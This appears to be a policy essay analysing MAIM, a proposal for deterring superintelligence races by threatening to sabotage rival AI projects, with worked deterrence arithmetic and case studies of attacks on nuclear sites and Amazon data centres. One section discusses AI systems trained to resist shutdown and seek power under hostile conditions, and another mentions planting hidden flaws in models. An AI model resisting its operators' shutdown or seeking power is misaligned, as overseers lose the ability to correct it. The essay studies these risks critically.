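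### Is MAIM already the default?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default condition. It doesn't require a treaty, because states can already spy on and disable one another's AI projects and only need to recognise this. Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether this was a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of the proposal, replying under their article, said it was both. The defender argued that large AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have reasons to attack them, and that states should keep the projects vulnerable even if technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

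Hendrycks was more cautious in the Lawfare interview, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr finds that neither government seems to be thinking in these terms. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

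This is a serious problem for the claim. AI projects may be vulnerable to sabotage by default, but deterrence isn't the default, because a threat that nobody has noticed can't deter anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it.

A reader's comment on the Center's newsletter relayed the writer Robert Wright's point that if forecasts of rapid progress are right, a rational adversary should have begun sabotaging American projects by now. The public might not know if one had. But a rival may also leave a project alone because it expects to steal the results. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts such theft as sabotage, since it too narrows the gap between the two states. Theft also spreads the dangerous system to a second state, which makes loss of control more likely.

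### Measures to steady the standoff

Without some agreed limits, MAIM could consist of little more than nervous governments attacking each other's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to prevent this.

Governments would declare their escalation ladders in advance, so that nobody would mistake an attack on an AI project for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, much as the nuclear powers came to target each other's military bases instead of their populations. A strike would then kill fewer people, and the loss of a power station would not cut off a city's electricity.

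Inspections would help rivals distinguish a data centre used to pursue superintelligence from one that runs chatbots. AI systems might do some of the inspecting and, without revealing a site's secrets, report whether it had kept to the rules. This would supply part of the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs.

A joint off-switch would go further by letting more than one government halt a project. It would be more reliable than sabotage and much less likely to cause a misunderstanding. A state that planned to cheat would have an obvious reason to refuse one, but its rivals could take the refusal as some evidence of its intentions.

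The most surprising measure is an agreement not to harden AI facilities against attack. It is modelled on the ABM Treaty's ban on national missile defences. Hendrycks told Lawfare that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, damage a company's competitiveness and make the standoff less stable. Yet the proposal also calls for guarding AI models closely enough to keep them from terrorists, and it is not obvious that laboratories could do this while remaining vulnerable to foreign intelligence services.

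A leading state might reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could instead harden and conceal its projects and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this risky, but perhaps no riskier than MAIM without clear rules, and it would preserve the chance of winning. MAIM depends most on the leader's agreement, but it also requires the largest concession from the leader, which would have to accept something close to the present balance of power.

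### How MAIM differs from MAD

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Hendrycks said he used the acronym largely as an allusion, and Hendrycks and Khoja say the argument rests on features of AI rather than on the nuclear parallel.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's cities and industry | To disable a rival's AI project |
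| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Who suffers from this | The attacker, whose own attack has already devastated the victim | Mainly the builder, unless sabotage leads to war |
| Does this protect the state that acts? | No, because the attack has already happened | Yes, if the sabotage works |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |

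Most of the differences between MAD and MAIM come from timing. Under MAD, a government can wait until it is attacked because its submarines will survive to retaliate. In Tan's model, a state that controls AGI dominates its rival so completely that no second strike is possible, so the rival has to act earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strictly speaking, most of it would be prevention, because the saboteur wants to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whether or not an attack is imminent.

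MAIM is therefore largely deterrence by denial. A state disables a rival's project so that it can't succeed, and the rival loses its investment. The threat includes punishment mainly at the top of the escalation ladder, where the rival might also lose things unrelated to AI.

A threat to sabotage a dangerous AI project is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage may save the government that carries it out, so the government doesn't have to give up the option of backing down to show that it is serious. But the same benefit makes it harder to assure rivals that they will be left alone if they stay below the threshold. A state may be tempted to act early, or against a rival that has stayed below the threshold, just to be safe.

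MAD and MAIM both involve a catastrophe that could strike everyone. Under MAD, the threatened retaliation would turn one country's disaster into a disaster for both, whereas the shared catastrophe under MAIM is loss of control of AI, which successful sabotage is supposed to prevent. The sabotage itself harms mostly the builder. It is "mutual" only in that each side could sabotage the other, and a state with no advanced AI project of its own has little to lose from it.

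Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In this view, nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would make striking first a policy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that they disperse, conceal and defend their facilities, which is nearly the opposite of agreeing not to harden them.

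One side draws on the ABM Treaty, which kept cities vulnerable, and the other on submarines, which kept weapons safe. An AI project resembles an unfinished weapon. Just as a state with exposed missiles might hurry to launch them, a laboratory that expected sabotage next month might rush to finish this month, especially if success would let it block the attack. Mazarr is right about that danger, but MAD deterred states from using weapons they already had, whereas MAIM is meant to stop them from acquiring one. If the projects were invulnerable, rivals could not stop them by denial.

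### Does losing the project deter anyone?

In an earlier critique, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues raised a simpler problem. A state loses its AI project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try.

Suppose, using numbers that are again not from the proposal, that superintelligence is worth 100 to the builder after allowing for the risk of losing control, and that the attempt costs 10. If sabotage works with probability *s*, trying is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 10, so the builder holds back only if sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. If the prize is worth 1,000, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. A larger prize gives rivals a stronger motive to interfere, but it also makes the builder more willing to risk sabotage.

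Success also requires several things to go right. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Suppose, for illustration, that China would then have a 70 per cent chance of acting, and that its sabotage would have a 70 per cent chance of working. The builder would face a 34 per cent chance of being stopped, far below what the example requires.

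The threshold provides a partial answer. A state that avoids a fully automated research effort can keep the rest of its AI industry, so restraint no longer means losing the whole programme. If its data centres also earn 40 from ordinary services, and an attack would destroy those earnings too, the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter it falls from 90 to about 64 per cent. This works only if the attack is severe enough to put the data centres out of action, because quietly spoiling one training run would leave the ordinary business intact. More severe attacks therefore deter more, but they are also more likely to start a war.

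Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat might steer the state towards slower and less dangerous methods. The state would also have to spend money on defences, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions to others. These benefits are real, but they help manage a race rather than prevent one. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, found that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence.

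### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to prevent superintelligence for ever. In their conclusion, they hope that ordinary AI will make countries richer and give them more to lose from conflict, so that relations between the great powers can improve. States could then jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion, accepting very little risk and agreeing beforehand on how to share the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask only that MAIM hold "for some years", until states can verify one another's restraint more reliably.

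Deterrence by sabotage may not last many years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms and chips to keep improving during the standoff until dangerous projects no longer need large data centres, which would leave fewer obvious targets to sabotage. The states would also have to settle the terms of a joint superintelligence project before it succeeded, because whoever controlled a finished superintelligence might be able to ignore both the agreement and any threat to enforce it.

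### What a long standoff would do to AI systems

The rivals would keep building AI below the threshold, and the standoff might influence what they build. In *Children of War*, Kuhn (2025) fears that AI developed under hostile conditions would itself become hostile. One possible cause is training data. Many early chatbots identified themselves as ChatGPT because the text they learned from contained many of ChatGPT's answers. Systems trained on material about saboteurs and enemies might similarly learn to distrust their users.

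MAIM also gives developers a reason to design systems that resist shutdown, because foreign agents may try to shut them down. But developers themselves need to be able to shut a system down if it misbehaves. A saboteur with stolen credentials can look like an authorised operator, so a system that guards well against saboteurs may become less obedient to its operators. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that developers would want AI that could prevail over a powerful adversary, which would reward systems for seeking power. They also note that governments would train AI to serve their own interests even without MAIM, so it is unclear how much worse MAIM would make the problem.

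One reply is that delay gives researchers longer to learn how to control advanced AI and governments longer to prepare. Tan's formula for safety research gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between more time and slower learning. At the rate of learning used earlier, the chance of disaster is 37 per cent after two years of research. A standoff that added four years would reduce it to 5 per cent. If hostility halved the rate of learning for all six years, the chance would still fall to 22 per cent. The rate would have to fall by two-thirds to cancel the benefit of the extra years.

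That calculation favours delay, but it assumes that researchers use the time for safety and that the systems they study do not become harder to control. Hendrycks expects companies to keep competing at full speed in areas such as robots, chips and drones, so much of their talent may go there instead of to safety. Secrecy could also stop the two sides from sharing what they learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the net effect on alignment is unclear.

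Kuhn's objection is strongest against a standoff without the stabilising measures, because developers who expect constant intrusion will want machines that resist it. If developers have accepted inspections and a joint off-switch, they need machines that will let outsiders turn them off.

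## Could a forbidden project be detected and stopped?

Inspections and joint off-switches work only if the builder agrees to them. Without an agreement, a rival has to find a forbidden project itself and be able and willing to attack it. David Abecassis of MIRI turned the usual conditions for deterrence into a seven-item checklist. Two items concern the builder's calculation. In the earlier example, the builder held back only if sabotage was more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. The other five concern the threshold and the rival's ability and will to respond, and they determine how close a real saboteur could get to 90 per cent. One of the five is that a state must not be able to build the dangerous system without crossing the threshold.

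### Which event would trigger sabotage?

Hendrycks's preferred threshold for a response is an AI research effort that runs without human researchers. Abecassis thinks this is about as late a threshold as a rival could choose. A company with thousands of AI systems writing ordinary software could switch them to AI research, which might produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. The rival would have to notice the switch and respond before the research produced such a weapon.

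Experts disagree about how much time governments would have to intervene. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days, which no government could interrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. Oscar Delaney of IAPS points out that very slow progress would also undermine the argument for sabotage, because the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. The threat of sabotage makes most sense if the takeoff lasts between a few months and a few years.

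Wildeford and Delaney use the term "salami slicing problem" for the gradual approach to full automation, in which no single step is worth a war. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has already provided a good example in its investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that this was probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had apparently already passed the point that its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". A foreign government will find it even harder to tell whether a company has passed its own threshold if insiders have to interpret a long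 report to decide.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague thresholds by pointing out that many laws rely on words such as "reasonable". They consider tax law, which tries to spell everything out, unusually fragile, though they concede that "AGI" would be too vague to deter anyone. But laws are backed by courts, which have given "reasonable" a meaning over thousands of cases and whose verdicts both sides have to accept. AI rivals would have no judge and very few cases to learn from. Delaney's comparison with Russian aircraft near NATO territory is closer to the situation of AI rivals. Nobody has announced exactly what a Russian pilot must do to get shot down, yet the risk still restrains Russia. However, both sides there have had decades of practice and can see the aircraft.

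Abecassis would move the threshold back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are much easier to detect, and they come early enough to leave time for a response. But this threshold would prevent advanced AI altogether, along with many of its benefits. It would also be harder to enforce by threat, because few people would believe that a government would risk war over a factory whose chips might only be used to run chatbots.

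### Could the threshold be a number?

A measurement of AI progress might make salami slicing harder. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed using "loss" in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means a better model. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits on loss and promise not to cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. He proposed voluntary restraint, but governments could in principle use the same measurement to set a threshold for sabotage.

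Governments would have trouble choosing a loss limit. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Below 0.8, models became extremely good at mathematics and cybersecurity, but Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 and doesn't know what they will be. A government that threatened to attack any project whose model went below 0.70 would not know which abilities it was trying to prevent.

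A builder could also make its models much more capable without exceeding a limit on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a measure of capability. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

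Comparing countries would be harder still. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that perplexity changes with the test data and with how a model divides up text. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, so even a willing Chinese company couldn't reproduce the measurement.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are easy to find. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* describes a planned complex in the United Arab Emirates that would need five gigawatts of power, more than two Hoover Dams produce. Each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion. A rival can photograph the buildings, estimate how much electricity they use and try to trace chip purchases.

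Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and buildings may be poor guides to progress, because progress also depends on better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data, which can't be photographed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, although DeepSeek was not trying to hide its work.

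Efficiency may since have become more important. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thought that a very large part of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently rather than from having more of it. Satellite images would not show that a data centre had become twice as productive.

Companies also delay releasing their best models. An acceleration in progress became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. From the public models alone, someone could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump.

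Spies could fill some of these gaps, and Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that they already try. According to AI Frontiers, spying may be easier for China than for the United States, because Chinese companies have closer ties to their government and are harder to infiltrate than American ones, although many Chinese companies publish their models. But a spy who can check a company's progress can usually also steal its work, so the company has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. It might also plant false information to seem further behind than it is.

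A government could have good information and still misread it. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. They might see exactly what an American company was doing and not consider it dangerous.

### Most alarms could be false

Suppose 10 of a country's 200 large AI sites are breaking the rules. A rival's intelligence service detects 90 per cent of violators, but also raises false alarms at 10 per cent of the 190 innocent sites. It will identify 9 violators and wrongly accuse 19 innocent sites, so only about a third of its 28 alarms will be true.

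The service could wait for two separate checks to agree before raising an alarm, such as satellite images and a human source. If their errors are independent, a much larger share of the alarms will be true, but the service will miss more violations.

| Violators | Checks needed for an alarm | Alarms that are true | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site in 20 | One | 32 per cent | 10 per cent |
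| 1 site in 20 | Two | 81 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 1 site in 100 | One | 8 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 site in 100 | Two | 45 per cent | 19 per cent |

As deterrence improves, there are fewer violators, so a rival has less reason to trust any particular alarm. Different sources of evidence may also be misleading in the same way. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Satellite images, electricity use and purchasing records would all seem to confirm the officials' mistaken conclusion.

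The governments most frightened of AI are the most likely to attack a harmless project by mistake. In the earlier example, a rival that sabotaged the project lost 20 and averted an expected harm of 30 if it mainly feared dominance, or 104 if it was terrified of a loss of control. That example assumed that the project was dangerous. If there is only a 32 per cent chance of that, the expected harms averted fall to about 10 and 33. The first state should now wait for better evidence, but the second should attack, even though about two out of three such attacks would hit an innocent site.

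Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, since governments that can't see what their rivals are doing will be tempted to attack early whether or not anyone has proposed a theory of deterrence. Their escalation ladder also includes milder responses to a doubtful alarm, such as more spying or a brief disruption. They are right about the source of the danger, and a mild first response would make mistakes less harmful. But a government that has prepared its attacks in advance and declared them legitimate will find it easier to act on a false alarm. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which the two sides would watch each other with near paranoia.

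### How much warning would there be?

OpenAI's published loss figures give a rough idea of how quickly warning time can shrink. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to 13 of the company's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Suppose a rival learns that OpenAI has reached a loss of 0.76, the level at which its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and wants to act before OpenAI reaches 0.70. The rival would have about two years and nine months at the old pace, but less than five months at the new one. If its spies needed three of those months to learn of the model and convince their leaders that it mattered, the rival would have less than two months left to act.

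Published data would have been little help because OpenAI released its figures in November 2026, nine months after the acceleration began. On METR's trend, loss fell by about 0.12 in that time, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then produced results all at once. If so, close observers of the company could have explained most of the jump from public information. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. But Pachocki thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

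gw's explanation is plausible, but it isn't very reassuring for a government that relies on sabotage. A foreign intelligence service would have seen two years of slow progress in pretraining, followed by a sudden leap. Explaining a leap afterwards is much easier than predicting it, and sabotage requires a prediction. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that a fully automated research effort would take months to produce superintelligence, but a rival could easily spend most of those months working out that it had begun.

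### Would an attack stop the project or only delay it?

A rival that identified the right project in time would still have to do lasting damage. Developers monitor training closely and save copies of the model as they go. If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developers can return to an earlier copy and lose only the work done since. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread through different kinds of machines run by different organisations, and an operator who noticed it could turn off the power.

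Missiles and drones do more damage, but they have to hit enough of the right buildings. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller argue that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy a model if the company has copies elsewhere. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the projects, but he had yet to see it halt one. He acknowledges the sample is small.

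Delaney suggests that, besides attacking hardware or chip supplies, a saboteur could plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The builder might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes. At the extreme, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics and power grids across the United States and delay AI development by years, but few governments would see that as a limited response.

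An attack delays a project less if the owner has spread the work across many sites. Suppose a training run needs 100 days. If it depends on a single site and an attack closes that site for six months, the project stops for six months. If the owner has divided the work equally among ten sites and the attacker closes three, the other seven can finish in 143 days. To make the run take 1,000 days, the attacker would have to close nine of the ten. However, spreading the work makes training less efficient even if nobody attacks.

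Better algorithms also help a damaged project recover. Suppose an attack destroys three-quarters of a company's chips, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. After 16 months, the surviving chips could do what all the chips could do before the attack, even if the company had replaced none of the destroyed ones.

A saboteur may only need to delay a rival project. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. If that were still true, an attack that stopped the leading American project for a year would put China ahead. The attack would do much less to prevent a loss of control, because two projects would then be close to superintelligence, and the people running the damaged one would be in a hurry.

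### What past attacks achieved

Governments have more experience of attacking nuclear programmes than AI projects. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Abecassis estimates that it affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Some American officials thought it delayed Iran's programme by between 18 months and two years. Other experts thought the delay was much shorter, since Iran soon replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium.

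In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. Instead, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, which foreign intelligence services badly underestimated. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The raid may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb, but it may also have given Saddam a stronger reason to want one.

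In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026. Perry World House judged later that year that the two countries' efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its programme had not succeeded.

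As part of its response, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones on 1 March 2026, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, in Tom's Hardware, describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage. Amazon divides its Emirati operations into three zones so that the failure of one won't interrupt service, but the attack disabled two. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions.

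More than six months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. In July Iran had claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that some customers permanently lost data. Many others moved their work to other regions, of which Amazon has dozens. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as local and limited, unlike earlier software failures that had caused outages around the world.

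| Attack | Delay or disruption | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | The reactor never operated, and Iraq had no bomb ten years later | Iraq's scientists and its desire for a bomb |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Estimates range from very little to two years | Most of the centrifuges |
| Iran's nuclear sites, 2025 | Estimates range from a few months to two years | Expertise and probably much of the enriched uranium |
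| Amazon data centres, 2026 | Two sites mostly offline for more than six months | Amazon's capacity in other regions |

The Amazon attack is the best evidence that Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the vulnerability of data centres. Drones that are cheap by military standards disabled expensive buildings for half a year, and AI data centres are usually larger and so easier to hit. The attack also supports their critics, because Amazon had other buildings, but a company whose latest model depended on one enormous site would have lost much more.

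Iraq and Iran both responded to attacks by making their nuclear programmes harder to find or hit. Owners of data centres may do the same. Emirati officials have already suggested building some underground and installing drone defences nearby. Burying AI data centres would be difficult and expensive, but an owner that has lost a $50 billion site may be willing to pay more to protect the next. A saboteur's first attack is therefore likely to be its most effective. The nuclear programmes that were attacked and Amazon's damaged data centres were all in countries without nuclear weapons.

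### Would anyone strike a nuclear power?

An attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear-armed state, which Wildeford and Delaney argue could deter it. The United States has threatened to answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that threat might already cover a cyberattack on a data centre. A missile strike would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might accept the chance of future American domination rather than risk immediate nuclear war.

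The saboteur's expected loss of 20 in the sabotage example could represent a 2 per cent chance of a war in which it would lose 1,000. Suppose the builder promises massive retaliation, raising that chance to 10 per cent and the expected loss to 100. The state that is terrified of losing control would still attack a project it knew to be dangerous, since it would expect to avert a harm of 104. But if it were only 81 per cent sure that the project was dangerous, it would expect to avert a harm of 84 and should hold back. A builder can therefore deter sabotage with a moderately credible threat if the other state is also unsure what the builder is doing, which gives the builder a good reason to be secretive.

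Like other nuclear threats, however, the builder's threat may not be credible, because an American president might not start a nuclear war over a ruined data centre. A saboteur that limits the damage may therefore face only a limited response. India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan in May 2025, and the fighting between these two nuclear powers ended within days. The cases are not very similar, because India was responding to a terrorist attack rather than trying to stop Pakistan from becoming stronger. But the strikes show that nuclear weapons don't always deter attacks on a country's territory.

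Delaney thinks that starting low on the escalation ladder could help China overcome its reputation for issuing "final warnings" and not acting on them. But the attacks a state would be most willing to carry out are also the easiest for a project to recover from.

Location could matter a great deal. An American AI company that builds in the Gulf to save time and money gives its country's rivals a target they can hit without bombing the United States. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon's site in Bahrain because it hosted American military work, though Iran and the United States were already at war.

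Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and argue that mutual assured destruction would also have seemed absurd to people in 1930. But attitudes would need to change before a crisis. At present most people regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. A government that attacked first would have to explain to its citizens and allies why a computer program justified the attack, and might be unable to reveal its evidence.

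It would also have to decide quickly, before the builder succeeded and became able to block the attack. If it waited too long, the threat would become ineffective just as the danger became obvious to everyone.

### What a rival could verify

Better information would improve almost every part of this calculation. Suppose inspectors visited the 28 suspected sites in the earlier example, cleared nine in ten of the innocent ones and never cleared a guilty one. Even these imperfect inspections would raise the share of accusations that were true from 32 to 83 per cent and prevent most mistaken attacks.

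Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it needs inspections to see. It could instead threaten something unrelated to AI until the builder let inspectors in, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can begin with its own spies and sabotage and add inspections later, and that governments won't bother to develop verification without a strong reason. This partly answers the objection, since even crude intelligence may be enough to make a builder fear sabotage, which gives a builder with nothing to hide a reason to accept inspections. But a builder that is hiding a violation will prefer to live with the threat of sabotage than let inspectors in.

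The available and proposed methods of verification would confirm quite different things.

| Method | What a rival could confirm | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how powerful it is | What it is doing, and any smaller sites |
| Checks on the location of chips | That declared chips are where their owner says they are | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones are computing |
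| Inspection of a data centre's work | Whether it is training a large model or serving customers | Work done elsewhere, and new algorithms |
| Shared figures for pretraining loss | How good a model was after the first stage of training | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Evaluators inside the company | How much AI is speeding up its research | Whatever the company withholds |

The detection methods that need the least cooperation reveal the least about automated research, the activity Hendrycks most wants to deter. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can investigate automated research, but only with the company's help. The public version of the study omitted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. A company that withholds such details from the American public is unlikely to show them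 to Chinese inspectors.

Agreements that limit large collections of chips would be easier to verify. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that rivals can probably see and disrupt advanced projects fairly well today, because training still requires many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only while rivals can do both. If developers learn to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips, inspectors might miss a forbidden project even if they count every large data centre correctly.

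## Preventive attack and the promises that might avert it

Inspectors can find out what a state is building, but not what it will do with the result. A rival that knew everything about an AI project might still attack it, for fear of how the builder would behave once dominant. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop another state from becoming stronger. The builder might avert it by convincing the rival that it had nothing to fear, but a state on the verge of dominance would find that hard.

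### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement they would both prefer to fighting. One reason states sometimes fail to reach a settlement, Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that they may not trust each other to keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites later work by the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed that a shift in power can lead to war even if each side has complete information about the other.

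Suppose two states each have 50 per cent of the world's influence, and one of them is close to building a superintelligence. Its rival thinks there is a probability *p* that its own share will fall from 50 to 10. An attack on the project would cost the rival 15 and would succeed half the time. On average it would save the rival 0.5 × *p* × 40, so the rival attacks when

0.5 × *p* × 40 > 15,

that is, when *p* is above 75 per cent.

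Now suppose that the rival is certain to lose its influence if it waits, which would leave it with 10. Attacking gives it an even chance of 50 or 10, an average of 30, but the attack uses up 15, so it has 15 left on average. The builder could therefore prevent the attack by leaving its rival with 16 instead of 10. The builder would give up only 6, whereas it would lose 20 on average if attacked, even without counting the damage. Both states would gain from the deal. But once the builder is dominant, its rival can no longer threaten it, so the builder has no reason to hand over the 6, and the rival attacks because it can foresee this.

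This is the commitment problem. Both states understand the situation, and both would be better off if the builder could make a binding promise. Giving the rival something in advance would help only if the builder couldn't take it back later, and a dominant state could take back most things.

Schelling's assurance, the promise not to shoot a man who stops, is easier to make credible because the man with the gun may have reasons to keep his word, such as avoiding a fight or a murder charge. The builder has to promise how it will act at a time when nobody may be able to enforce the promise.

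### When would leaders attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by RAND, gives the fullest account of how the commitment problem might apply to AI. It uses a framework of four variables and three scenarios to examine how pressure for preventive war might develop.

The first factor is the expected shift in the balance of power. According to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the danger of preventive attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that falls behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to fight.

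The second variable is how well the available kinds of attack would work. The third is the losses and risks the attacker would face, including the risk that a limited attack leads to general war. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They may expect the rival to attack them later, or to make intolerable demands once it is stronger. A government that expects to fight anyway may prefer to do so before its position gets worse.

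The table changes one variable at a time in the example above. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Burdette and Demelash.

| What changes | New value | The rival attacks if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 75 per cent |
| The shift in power: the rival expects to recover half of what it loses | Loss of 20 instead of 40 | It never attacks |
| Effectiveness: the attack is more likely to succeed | 80 per cent instead of 50 | 47 per cent |
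| Cost: the attack is more likely to start a general war | 30 instead of 15 | It never attacks |
| Inevitability: the rival expects a costly war later anyway | Extra cost of 5 instead of 15 | 25 per cent |

Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, although their summary gives no number. Their reasoning is persuasive because leaders would have to believe several things at once: that the shift was decisive and permanent, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies determined to destroy them, and that force would prevent it without causing the general war they feared. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of current opinion about the risk, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

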